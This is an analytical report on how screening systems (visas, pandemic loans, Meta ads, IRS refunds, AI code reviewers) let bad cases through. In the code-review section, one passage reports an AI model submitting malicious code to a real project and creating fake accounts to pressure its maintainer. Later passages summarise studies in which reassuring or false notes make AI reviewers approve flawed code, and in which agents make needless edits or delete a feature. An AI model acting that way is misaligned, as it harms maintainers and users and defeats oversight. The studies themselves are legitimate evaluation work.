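The way overstayers come to light distorts the picture further. Of the 100 people, 85 had claimed asylum, which brings a person to the Home Office's attention. Someone who overstays without claiming asylum and works for cash may never receive a notice. One senior manager told the inspectors that the lack of data on overstayers made little difference to visa decisions, because nearly all of them claimed asylum. The 85 cases don't establish this, because the Home Office has no reliable estimate of how many overstayers there are and so cannot know how many never claim.

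Some of these approvals may have been reasonable on the evidence. Seven of the 100 had visited Britain before and left as their visas required, and another seven had travelled without incident in the Schengen area, the group of European countries without internal border checks. Officers normally count such a history in an applicant's favour.

Visa teams receive weekly reports of people who came on a visa and claimed asylum, and they look for errors in the decisions to grant those visas. But enforcement teams did not routinely tell visa teams when they served someone with a notice for overstaying. Officers said they would find such feedback useful, and the inspectors recommended that enforcement teams report every confirmed case of overstaying.

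Britain admits seasonal farm workers for up to six months under visa rules that do not test whether an applicant is genuine. Officers can refuse applicants who are under a re-entry ban or meet another specific ground for refusal, but they cannot refuse people because they doubt them, even if those people have overstayed before. An officer who grants this visa to a likely overstayer may therefore have made no error, because the leniency is in the rule. In the 18 months to June 2025, the Home Office processed 65,461 of these applications and interviewed two applicants. Over roughly a year, it served 874 seasonal workers with notices for overstaying. For control, it relies on the six organisations that sponsor the workers, which can lose their licences if too many workers overstay.

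Rule changes can also affect which approvals count as errors of leniency. Until April 2025, officers found it hard to refuse a short-term English student whom they suspected of bad faith if the application contained nothing false. The Home Office then added an explicit test of genuineness, so approving the same application could be correct in March and an error of leniency in May.

### Canada's approve-only tools

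At Canada's immigration department, IRCC, a tool can find a routine visitor eligible, and an officer then does the security and criminal checks. This leaves the tool with the questions on which an error of leniency is hardest to spot. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *International Student Program Reforms*, a summary of an audit from March 2026, gives having enough money and intending to leave Canada afterwards as examples of what makes a student eligible. Visitors face similar questions. An officer who then looks for a criminal record is unlikely to discover that the applicant has invented a job or plans to stay. The officer can overturn the tool's finding, but this helps only if something makes the officer doubt it.

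IRCC also has officers fully review a share of the applications that its tools would approve. These reviews can find wrong approvals that no one disputed, which Britain's mandatory checks on green cases could not do. How much they reveal depends on how many cases are reviewed, whether the department picks them at random, and whether the officer knows the tool's answer. Knowing the answer makes the officer susceptible to the confirmation bias that worried Bolt. Even a blind review finds only errors that are visible in the file, so the officer may miss a good forgery that the tool also missed.

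### The Student Direct Stream

Canadian auditors have closely examined one fast lane for visas, the Student Direct Stream, where people approved the applications. The stream offered quicker study permits to residents of 14 countries. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's full audit report, *Les réformes du Programme des étudiants étrangers* (2026), describes a lighter eligibility review by processing staff. It mentions no automated approvals in the stream, so it gives no grounds for blaming the tools used by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC).

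Between 2022 and 2024, almost all the successful applicants in the stream came from India. IRCC's specialist units rate each country by the likelihood of forged documents, and staff are meant to check applications from high-risk countries more closely. The units rated India high-risk, and other countries with that rating had low approval rates, but Indian applicants in the stream still got the lighter review.

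In 2022 IRCC identified risks in the stream, and in August 2023 it reported that people who were not genuine students were using the stream to enter Canada. The warning signs included more forged documents and more asylum claims. Yet IRCC did not tell staff to check applications more closely, and the approval rate for Indian applicants in the stream rose from 61% in 2022 to 98% in 2024. IRCC's own warnings suggest that better applicants were not the reason for the rise, though that is possible in principle. IRCC closed the stream in November 2024.

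The overall approval rate for new study permits has since fallen, from 58% in 2023 to 38% in the first part of 2025. The auditors found that IRCC did not know why. Staff may be stopping more ineligible applicants or wrongly refusing more eligible ones, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which.

A newer check applies to all applicants. Since December 2023, IRCC has asked Canadian colleges and universities to confirm each applicant's acceptance letter through an online portal. Of about 841,000 letters, the schools confirmed 94.1% as genuine and flagged 1.4%, or 12,131, as possible frauds. They had cancelled another 1%, and staff handled the rest by hand. In remarks to a parliamentary committee, included in the Canada Border Services Agency's *Overview* (2026), IRCC described the system as effective at detecting and preventing fraud.

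Before the portal, staff had contacted schools about 30,832 letters over more than five years, and 13.8% turned out to be fraudulent, altered or no longer valid. The comparable share in the portal, counting flagged and cancelled letters, is about 2.4%. Staff probably picked the more suspicious letters to check by hand, although the portal may also have deterred some forgers. Applying the 13.8% to all applicants could therefore have greatly overestimated the problem.

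Staff also have to act on a warning. The auditors examined 51 applications whose letters the schools had flagged, and in 14 of them staff had not followed the standard procedure. Staff refused 12 of these for other reasons, which spared the applicants a possible five-year ban for misrepresentation. They approved the other two without following up the warning, so the error of leniency came after the check had worked.

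### What 800 false approvals led to

Three investigations by IRCC's risk units identified 800 study permits, issued between 2018 and 2023, whose holders had used forged documents or given false information. Of these holders, 710 had claimed to have studied abroad at institutions that either did not exist or sold diplomas for immigration purposes. The Student Direct Stream accounted for 541 of the permits, or 68%.

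The 800 are only the cases that three investigations found. IRCC approved about 457,000 new permits for post-secondary study in 2023 alone, and nobody has examined the rest in the same way, so the figure doesn't show what share of approvals were errors. The 68% is also weaker evidence against the stream than it looks, because the stream handled a large share of all study permits and the investigators chose where to look.

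The value of these cases is that the auditors could follow what happened next.

| What the 800 permit holders did next | People | Approved by the end of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to extend their studies, or to work or stay as a visitor | 501 | 351 |
| Applied for permanent residence | 124 | 105 |
| Claimed asylum | 110 | Not reported |
| Had no immigration status and an unknown location | 63 | – |
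| Died or left Canada | 2 | – |

Only one of the 800 is known to have left. The later approvals total 456, according to the radio station CJME, including the 105 grants of permanent residence. IRCC could have put a warning on these people's files, looked for an organiser behind the fraud or moved to withdraw their status. The auditors found that it had not considered enforcement in any of the 800 cases. IRCC said it could not act on the 110 asylum claimants until their claims were settled. With no warning on file, the staff who handled the next application could not know that colleagues had already found a fraud.

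When asked about the grants of permanent residence, the immigration minister, Lena Metlege Diab, said that staff review all applications to extend a student visa, CJME reports. But the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that this review was light too. Staff approved 94% to 95% of extensions between 2023 and 2025. They told the auditors they assumed applicants had passed a rigorous assessment before getting their first permit. They generally approved an extension if nothing suggested that the student was breaking the current permit's conditions.

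That assumption was wrong for people from the Student Direct Stream. The auditors drew a random sample of 156 extension applications, 43 of which came from students who had finished one programme and wanted to start another. Staff had approved 19 of the 43 despite signs of ineligibility, such as documents that did not show enough money. About 24 of the 43 students had originally used the stream, and they accounted for 17 of the 19 doubtful approvals. The other 19 or so students accounted for only two. The sample is small, and signs of ineligibility are not proof, but the gap between the two groups is wide. Among the 800 permit holders whom the risk units had caught, 52 later obtained a study extension.

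The light check at the first stage had thus become the reason for a light check at the second. Closing the stream stopped new applicants from using it but didn't address those already in Canada, whose risk the auditors recommended that IRCC reassess. In the Government of Canada's *Statement from Minister Metlege Diab on the Auditor General of Canada’s report* (2026), the minister accepted the recommendations on following up suspected fraud and noted that the audit covered only the first 18 months of a reform that runs through 2027.

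### Looking for the students who stayed

Colleges and universities also report students who may be breaking the conditions of their permits, for example by not attending. In 2023 and 2024 they flagged 153,324 students. IRCC had money to investigate 2,000 cases a year and opened 4,057 investigations, or fewer than three for every 100 flagged.

IRCC completed 3,105 of those investigations and found that 1,401 students were studying as they should and 50 were not. The other 1,654 never replied. The share of students in completed investigations who were breaking the rules could therefore be anywhere from 1.6%, if everyone who didn't reply had a good excuse, to 55%, if none of them did. Even an exact figure would not measure false approvals, because a student who was genuine on arrival may drop out later.

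The auditors learned more when they started from everyone whose study permit had expired, rather than from people already under suspicion. About 549,000 study permits expired in 2024. IRCC's records showed that 93% of the holders had permission to remain in Canada. The other 39,500 or so should have left. The border agency compared their names with its arrival and departure records and confirmed that about 16,000 had left. It did not confirm a departure for the remaining 23,500 or so, about 4% of the original group.

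This is still not an error rate for approvals. The auditors did not check how complete the border agency's records are, and some of the 23,500 may have left without being recorded, or applied honestly and changed their plans later. The 93% also includes people who used one false approval to obtain another, like many of the 800. But the auditors counted both the students who left and those who may have stayed, which was not possible with Britain's sample of 100 overstayers. IRCC had not been tracking which students were due to leave each year, or whether they had left.

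## What do fraud screens let through?

Fraud screens should reveal more about errors of leniency than visa systems do, because money is usually easier to trace than a traveller. A fraudulent borrower stops repaying, a cheated shopper complains to the bank, and a victim of tax identity theft eventually files a real return. How much anyone learns from this evidence depends largely on who lost the money.

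### Loans approved in batches

In 2020 the US Small Business Administration (SBA) ran two emergency loan programmes for firms hit by the pandemic. It made disaster loans directly, and it guaranteed loans that banks and other lenders made under the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP). Before the pandemic the SBA received about 65,000 disaster loan applications a year. By the end of July 2020 it had received more than 14 million, according to *Inspection of Small Business Administration's Initial Disaster Assistance Response* (2020), a report by the agency's inspector general. Congress had let the SBA approve applicants based on their credit scores and their own statements about their businesses, without a tax return.

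A subcontractor's software, which used fixed rules, checked each disaster-loan application against outside databases in less than a second, then recommended approval, refusal or manual review. Jovita Carranza, then head of the SBA, wrote of the system's "rule-driven recommendations" in a letter quoted by the watchdog group POGO, and insisted that people made all the decisions.

For many loans, this was not true in practice. Applications without a major warning went to a team leader in batches of 25 to 50, and the leader approved the whole batch. *Idle on EIDL Fraud* (2022), a staff report from the House of Representatives' Democratic-led Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, found that team leaders could not open the individual files. The SBA may have approved as many as 1.6 million of its 3.9 million disaster loans without any employee looking at the applications. The software had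 flagged problems in some of them, but the SBA had already told the subcontractor to put applications in batches even if they had two minor fraud indicators, such as a phone number that did not belong to the business.

The SBA approved nearly all the batched applications but fewer than half of those sent for manual review. The software sent the more suspicious cases to the reviewers, so the gap doesn't show that batching was too lenient.

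Manual review had its own weaknesses. The SBA expected loan officers to decide at least four applications an hour and team leaders 10 to 12. In its guide, the SBA told officers to approve applicants who had failed an online identity check, and even some whose details were inconsistent because records listed the owner as dead. One applicant sent in 38 applications, which the software correctly flagged as potential frauds or duplicates. Different officers reviewed some of them and overrode the warnings, and the SBA paid out at least two loans totaling $384,600.

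The software checked an applicant's bank account if the bank held enough information, but it did not check again if the applicant later switched accounts, and no reviewer was likely to notice this mistake. A fraudster could pass the check with a stranger's account number and then substitute a different one. The inspector general found 281,414 approved loans, worth $14.3 billion, whose account number had changed, though some applicants had only corrected a typing error. In August 2020 the subcontractor began to recheck changed accounts, and the SBA cut back batch approval.

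The PPP started with even less screening. *COVID-19 Relief* (2025), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that in 2020 the SBA checked these loans only for duplicate applications. In January 2021, after it had approved about two thirds of the money, the SBA added 19 fixed rules, including one that checked whether the business had existed before the pandemic.

Machine learning was used later, when borrowers applied to have their PPP loans forgiven. From November 2020, a contractor's model assessed these applications for fraud risk and cleared batches of flagged loans that it rated low-risk. The contractor had trained the model on earlier reviews to recognise loans that were likely to be approved. Reviewers could have approved dishonest borrowers, and any such leniency would carry over into the model's ratings.

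### $200 billion or $36 billion?

The inspector general's staff searched the SBA's disaster loan data for patterns typical of fraud. They found $62.7 billion in loans to applicants who shared an internet address with another borrower, $26.7 billion to applicants who shared an email address and $15.4 billion to businesses that shared a street address. These groups overlap, so their totals cannot be added. A single internet address accounted for 245 loans. The inspector general acknowledged that an accountant who applied on behalf of several clients would produce the same pattern.

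Further indicators, including links to identity theft, brought the total for disaster loans and grants to $86 billion. In June 2023 the inspector general estimated that the two programmes together had paid out more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent loans, or about 17% of the money. The SBA disputed this and published its own estimate of about $36 billion in likely fraud.

The word "potentially" accounts for much of the gap. For its figure, the SBA used software to flag files and had people review them to decide whether fraud was likely, so it treated a warning sign only as a reason to look. The agency had similarly objected in 2020 that the inspector general had too little evidence that the loans had gone to ineligible businesses.

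A count of loans with warning signs includes some honest borrowers and misses a careful fraudster who sends one application from one computer with a forged payroll. Reviewing the flagged files clears some of the honest borrowers but does not find that fraudster. Forgery was a common method, and GAO notes that the SBA's PPP screening had no check designed to catch it. The true figure could therefore lie between the two estimates or, less probably, outside them. A full review of randomly chosen loans, flagged and unflagged, would test both estimates.

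Repayment is a rough check for fraud, since a thief has little reason to pay back a loan. By March 2024 the SBA had written off $78.8 billion in disaster loans as unlikely to be recovered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SBA COVID-19 EIDL Financial Relief*. But honest restaurants also went bankrupt, and repayment is little help in measuring PPP fraud, because borrowers who met the program's conditions never had to repay.

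Both estimates measure the error share of approvals by dollar value, which is about 17% by the inspector general's count and 3% by the SBA's. Calculating a false-accept rate would also require the number of frauds that the SBA stopped. The agency referred 2.46 million blocked disaster-loan applications to the inspector general for likely fraud, along with 520,000 loans and advances that it had already paid. These figures give only an unreliable estimate that about one in six suspected frauds got through. The inspector general's office told GAO that it could not act on about two million of the referrals, some of which were duplicates or contained wrong information, and the calculation leaves out frauds that nobody suspected.

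The SBA, under new leadership, later cited the inspector general's $200 billion figure without objection, in an April 2026 announcement that it had sent 562,000 suspected fraudulent loans, worth $22.2 billion, to the Treasury for collection (SBA, 2026). In it, the SBA accuses the Biden administration of shielding these borrowers, much as the House panel had accused the first Trump administration of letting fraudsters in, and both documents are plainly partisan. According to the announcement, the inspector general had investigated fewer than 1,000 of the 562,000 borrowers, so for almost all of them no investigation had established whether the approval was an error.

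### Meta's 95% rule

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses an automated system to estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. Reuters described the system in November 2025, drawing on internal company documents, in an article reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta banned an advertiser only if the estimated likelihood of fraud was at least 95%. If an advertiser scored lower but still seemed likely to be a scammer, Meta ran its ads at a higher price. The use of a predictive score suggests machine learning, though Reuters does not describe the underlying model. Meta itself set the 95% threshold as a fixed rule.

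To see what such a rule lets through, suppose a platform has 30,000 advertisers (the numbers here are invented) and a model whose scores are accurate, so that 80 of every 100 advertisers who score 80% are scammers. On this platform, 1,000 advertisers score 97%, 1,000 score 80%, 1,000 score 60%, and the other 27,000 score 1%, which makes 2,640 scammers in all.

| Ban at or above | Scammers banned | Scammers left | False-accept rate | Honest advertisers banned |
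|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 970 | 1,670 | 63% | 30 |
| 75% | 1,770 | 870 | 33% | 230 |
| 50% | 2,370 | 270 | 10% | 630 |

At 95%, the platform almost never bans an honest business, and well over half the scammers stay. Lowering the threshold to 75% would remove another 800 scammers at the cost of 200 honest advertisers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each error is. If the harm from one wrongful ban is *D* and the harm from leaving one scammer in place is *L*, a platform that wants to minimise total harm should ban whenever the probability of fraud is above

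*D* / (*D* + *L*)

If a wrongful ban and a missed scammer do equal harm, the threshold for a ban should be 50%. A threshold of 95% makes sense only if a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as leaving a scammer in place. A wrongful ban can ruin a small shop that depends on Facebook for customers. But a scammer may defraud many people, so the 19 to 1 ratio is hard to defend on the public's behalf.

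Meta could reply that the surcharge prevents some of the harm, so *L* should include only what remains. Ads compete in an auction, and a suspected scammer who has to bid more will win fewer places. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said tests after the change showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue. The surcharge also increases what Meta earns from each suspicious ad it does show, and an honest advertiser with a score of 80% pays it too.

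Other rules made the screen more lenient. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes and keep their accounts. Some scams broke no rule at all, and when police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff concluded that only 23% violated its policies. As with Britain's visas for seasonal farm workers, the rules themselves were lenient, so a classifier that applied them perfectly would have let the same ads through.

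### How much of Meta's revenue came from scams?

Late in 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. A separate document put the income from scam ads with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion a year, and another estimated that users saw 15 billion such ads a day. The 10% is again the share of approvals that were errors, weighted by money, rather than a false-accept rate, which is the share of bad ads that were approved.

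Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said Meta had later found that the true share was lower, because the estimate counted many legitimate ads, but he did not give a corrected figure. He also said that the documents presented a selective view, that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging but hard to interpret, because people who expect no answer may stop reporting. An internal document from 2023 estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these.

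Evidence from China suggests that Meta partly chose how lenient to be. Meta calculated that about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure. Other things may have changed in those months, but the share fell while the team was working and rose after it was disbanded, which is fairly strong evidence that the team made a difference.

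Regulators were already interested before the article appeared. According to the documents, the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating ads for financial scams. A British regulator had found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-related scam losses in 2023. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to one internal document, the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that carried higher legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost.

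### Tax refunds, genuine and stolen

An American who has paid too much tax during the year files a return and gets a refund. A thief with that person's name and Social Security number can file first and collect the money. To prevent this, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) screens returns before it pays. Its filters hold returns that have characteristics of known and suspected identity theft until the taxpayer proves who they are. The IRS adjusts the criteria and thresholds as thieves change their methods, so at least part of the screen consists of rules that people set.

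The IRS has much better data on this screen's wrongful denials than Meta has on its own, because the IRS writes to everyone whose return it holds. If a taxpayer answers and passes the identity check, the return was genuine, and the IRS can count the hold as a mistake. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2019), an independent office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers, 63% of the returns stopped by the identity-theft filters in 2018 were genuine, as were 81% of those stopped by the other refund-fraud filters. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS stops billions in identity theft refunds* reports that the identity-theft share has more recently fallen slightly from 55%.

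The Taxpayer Advocate Service calls this share a "false positive rate", but it differs from the wrongful-denial rate, which is the share of all genuine returns that the IRS stops. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025) counted about 2.1 million returns flagged for possible identity theft in the 2025 filing season. If roughly 55% were genuine, the filters held up some 1.2 million honest taxpayers. The IRS processed nearly 139 million individual returns in the 2026 season (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2026). If the 2025 number was similar, the wrongful-denial rate was just under 1%, even though more than half of the flagged returns were genuine. The invented permit office showed the same pattern.

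Even at a rate below 1%, delays can leave people without money they need for rent. Genuine refunds were delayed by about 40 days in 2018, and by 2025 the IRS typically took several months to resolve a flagged return. The count of genuine returns may also be too low, because an honest person who never receives the letter or cannot pass the identity check looks the same in the data as a thief who has given up.

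The IRS counts $7 billion in fraudulent refunds that it prevented in 2024 and roughly the first eleven months of 2025. That figure covers only the fraud that the screen caught. Calculating a false-accept rate also requires the refunds that thieves collected, which the IRS can find only afterwards. It gets a lead when the real taxpayer files and it discovers that it already has a return under that taxpayer's number, or when employers' wage records arrive and contradict a return that it has already paid.

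Both kinds of evidence give only a minimum count. Many people with low incomes don't have to file, so they may never learn that a thief has filed in their name, and a false return that copies the victim's true wages will match the employer's records. The number of open cases is an even rougher guide. The IRS ended its 2025 fiscal year with 316,000 unresolved identity-theft cases, but resolving one took nearly two years on average, so the backlog reflects the agency's slowness as well as the number of thefts.

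### Who pays, and what gets counted

Each of these screens produces good figures on some errors and poor figures on others, depending largely on who loses money.

| Screen | Who pays for a false approval | Who pays for a wrongful denial |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic loans | Taxpayers | The business that needed the loan |
| Meta's advertisers | The scam victim | The honest advertiser, and Meta in lost sales |
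| Tax refunds | Taxpayers, and the person whose identity the thief used | The honest taxpayer, who waits |
| Online card payments | The shop or the bank | The shop in lost sales, and the customer |

The government guaranteed 100% of every PPP loan, so a bank that followed the programme's rules could pass the loss from a fraudulent loan on to the government. This removed the lender's usual motive for watching its approvals. It also gave the government a strong reason to count false approvals, but the government began counting in earnest only after most of the money had gone, and recovering money is much harder than withholding it. Investigations had recovered more than $2.8 billion by April 2026, according to SBA OIG (2026), against an estimate of $200 billion in potential fraud.

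Meta's position is stranger because it earns money from false approvals. According to a document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said that this was a projection and not a hard limit. The manager in charge noted that the allowance covered revenue lost from blocking scam ads as well as from blocking harmless ones by mistake. Under such a budget, even a team that made no mistakes could have removed less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta was earning every six months from the legally riskier scam ads.

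Unlike people wrongly granted visas, scam victims complain in large numbers. A scammer took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account, and the recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about it. A former colleague lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta, which did not bear the losses, took the account down.

With online card payments, wrongful denials are the errors that go unseen. If a shop accepts a stolen card, by contrast, the cardholder sees a strange charge on the statement and disputes it. The bank reverses the payment, and either the shop or the bank takes a loss with a recorded date and amount. The screen's operator can use these disputes to train its model and set its threshold. This record is far better than anything a visa office has, though disputes arrive weeks later, some cardholders never notice a small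 charge, and others dishonestly dispute purchases they made.

When a fraud screen declines an honest customer's card, the customer may try another card, buy from a competitor or give up. The shop sees a payment that its software judged fraudulent, and nothing later contradicts that judgement. If the shop counts every declined payment as fraud prevented, each wrongful denial makes the screen look better. To find out how many declined customers were honest, the shop could let through a small random share of the payments its screen would decline and wait for disputes, though this would allow some extra fraud.

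## How often do code-review bots approve changes they should reject?

Errors of leniency are easier to trace in software than in most other gatekeeping. When someone finds a bug, the project's version history shows which change introduced it and who approved that change. Researchers have used these records to test AI reviewers on changes known to have introduced bugs. In one large test, the best reviewer missed 28% of the bugs, and most of the others missed far more.

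### From proposal to live program

A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a proposal, usually called a pull request, that lists the lines to add and remove. Automated tests first run the code and compare the results with the expected ones, so they catch only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to test for. An AI reviewer may then read the change and comment on possible bugs, often only as advice. Finally, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge the change into the official code, from which it reaches users.

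The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that, in a July 2026 test by the institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

Some projects use a rule to merge certain changes with no person involved, usually routine updates to dependencies, the outside packages that a program relies on. Python Security's *Vulnerability in GitHub Actions workflow for PyPI* describes how the team behind PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, received so many separate updates from a bot that it added a second tool to group them. Merging such updates automatically is faster, but it depends on the outside packages staying trustworthy.

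### The Homebrew bot

Homebrew is a free tool for installing software, mainly on Macs. It uses short files called casks, which specify where to download an app and how to install it. When an app gets a new version, someone has to update the number in its cask, which is dull work that looks low-risk. Homebrew (2021) explains in its incident disclosure that a bot followed a fixed rule and approved any proposed change that altered only a cask's version. The approval triggered a second program, which merged the change.

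On 18 April 2021 a security researcher reported a way to get other changes past the bot. With Homebrew's permission, the researcher demonstrated it on one cask with a harmless change, which the bot approved. Homebrew then reversed the change and told users they didn't need to do anything.

The rule was reasonable, but the bot relied on other software to work out which lines a proposal changed, and an attacker could make that software leave lines out. The bot would then check only part of the change, and the project would merge all of it. A stricter rule would not have helped, because the bot could not apply any rule to the missing lines. Any gatekeeper that inspects an extract but approves the original can have this flaw.

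Homebrew removed both programs and revoked its bots' permission to change casks. It required a maintainer to review and approve every cask change, and began training more people to do this. CNCF TAG Security's *Compromise of code review and merge process*, an entry in a catalogue of software security incidents, includes the case, although only the demonstration cask was affected. Homebrew still lists human review of every change among its protections.

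### How many known bugs do AI reviewers miss?

AI now writes code faster than people can review it, which makes it tempting to automate the review too. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tests whether AI reviewers are ready, using 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before merging and missed the other half, which were therefore human errors of leniency. The researchers found the missed bugs by taking later bug fixes and tracing the lines they altered back to the change that had last touched them.

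Each AI reviewer received the project as it stood at the time, with no hint that the change contained a bug, and listed its findings in order of severity. The table shows the share of bugs missing from the first five findings.

| AI model | Missed, of bugs that human reviewers caught | Missed, of bugs that human reviewers let through |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 51% |
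| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 77% |

Across both groups, Opus 5 missed 28% and Opus 4.6 missed 52%. The two models are only five months apart, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones, so the best miss rate is probably lower now.

The reviewers wrote comments but did not vote on the changes, so these miss rates are not quite false-accept rates. A maintainer might reject a change for another reason when the reviewer misses the bug, or ignore the comment when the reviewer finds it. A team also cannot simply block every change that draws a comment, because Opus 5 made about six findings per change, and the researchers did not measure how many were false alarms.

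Miss rates also vary with the code. AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on changes meant to fix another bug, and better on severe bugs and bugs visible in the altered lines. In 800 more tests on private code from one large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the company's bugs were visible in the altered lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. A firm that relied on the open-source results could badly underestimate how many bugs its own AI reviewer misses.

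The collection is also limited to bugs that somebody eventually found. The undiscovered ones are probably subtler, in which case the true miss rate is higher.

Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Opus 5 together would have caught 82% of the bugs, but that figure depends on the researchers' choice to draw half of the bugs from those that people had caught. Opus 5 found 64% of the bugs that people had let through, which is a more useful figure. It is less certain whether a maintainer would have acted on those findings. In an earlier controlled experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, expert programmers who received AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones.

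*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results on 584 changes with known defects. The strongest systems found about a third of the defects, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial Google product, found 8.1%. The defects came from bug reports on code that projects had already merged, so these results should be compared with the right-hand column of the table. The strongest systems' miss rate of about 67% is within the range there, but Gemini Code Assist's 92% is well above it.

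### When the reviewer has to decide

In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) had four AI reviewers vote on AI-written fixes for 360 problems in Python projects. Each problem had one fix that passed a set of tests and one that failed. The reviewers, built on models from DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral and OpenAI, could read the fixes but not run them. In the main experiment, on 200 of the problems, the researchers told the reviewers that approving a bad fix would be ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

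Under this rule a reviewer that rejects everything loses exactly 1 point per problem, for the good fix it turns away. All four reviewers did worse. The one based on xAI's Grok-4.3 lost 1.37 points per problem, and the one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost 3.74. With *a* for the false-accept rate and *d* for the wrongful-denial rate, as before,

average loss = 10*a* + *d*

The GPT-5.5 reviewer approved between 27% and 37% of the failing fixes, despite the warning about their consequences, and Grok approved between 4% and 14%. These ranges follow from each reviewer's loss (3.74 for GPT-5.5) and the fact that *d* must lie between 0 and 1.

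Part of the problem was that the warning changed the reviewers' estimates of risk. The cost of a mistake doesn't affect whether a fix works, so it should change only the threshold for approval. When the stated cost changed, the estimated probability of failure moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. For three of the four reviewers, this was somewhat more than it moved between repeated runs of the same request. In a controlled comparison, three reviewers on average rated the same fixes as *less* likely to fail when the stated cost of failure was higher.

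The researchers then asked for the probability alone, combined it with a score from another model, and used ordinary code to apply the threshold. This avoided the worst losses, but the reviewers still made many errors. When both kinds of error carried the same penalty, the GPT-5.5 version approved 57.5% of fixes and lost 0.69 points per problem. These numbers imply that it approved 42% of the failing fixes and rejected 27% of the good ones. The other three versions approved between 53% and 60% of the failing fixes. With the ten-to-one penalty, all four versions rejected every fix.

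That result partly reflects the base rate, since half of the fixes in the experiment were bad. If only 10 of every 100 changes were bad, the GPT-5.5 version might do better than a blanket rule, assuming it kept the same error rates. With a penalty of 10 points for approving a bad change and 1 point for rejecting a good one, rejecting all 100 changes would total 90 points, approving them all would total 100, and following the reviewer would total about 66. The reviewer can therefore be worth using when bad changes are rare, even though it does worse than rejecting everything when half of them are bad.

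### The effect of a reassuring description

The information that comes with a change can make an AI reviewer stricter or more lenient. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 functions (self-contained pieces of code) with a known security flaw, along with the corrected version of each. They kept the code the same and varied the text around it, such as the description of the author, the result of an earlier check or the wording of the task. The table shows results for five of the models under a neutral and a reassuring wording of the task.

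| Model | False-accept rate, neutral | Wrongful-denial rate, neutral | False-accept rate, reassured | Wrongful-denial rate, reassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 10% | 86% | 31% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 63% | 47% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9% | 91% | 46% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 | 48% | 49% | 89% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 67% | 28% | 79% | 17% |

GPT 5.2 had a neutral false-accept rate of only 10%, but it also flagged 86% of the corrected functions. If a reviewer flagged code at random, its false-accept rate and its rate of flagging corrected code would add up to 100%, however often it flagged code. The pairs in the table add up to between 90% and 103%, so these models could barely tell flawed code from fixed code. The task was hard because the models saw each function in isolation, and several of the models are now old.

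Reassurance made the models less likely to flag code, whether good or bad, and no better at telling the two apart. The effect varied with the kind of reassurance. GPT 5.2, for example, flagged slightly more code when the researchers attributed it to a security expert.

Other instructions make reviewers more likely to reject code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models asked to judge code, explain the verdict and propose a fix often rejected correct code and approved comparatively little bad code. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), AI agents had to review and fix five sound changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 made needless edits in 64% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 made needless edits in 80% of its runs and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When the agents could consult a separate program that checked the code against set rules, they left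 the changes alone every time. Five changes are very few, and an instruction to fix something invites edits. Still, these results suggest that AI reviewers don't always err towards approval, though AI judges in general may lean that way.

More specific reassurances do seem to make AI reviewers more likely to approve flawed code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI reviewers notes on 916 pairs of flawed and corrected functions. The notes were written in the style of an automatic analysis tool, and some were false. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. They were less likely to verify notes that a check was present. British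 visa managers once had a similar practice of reviewing refusals of green applications but not grants.

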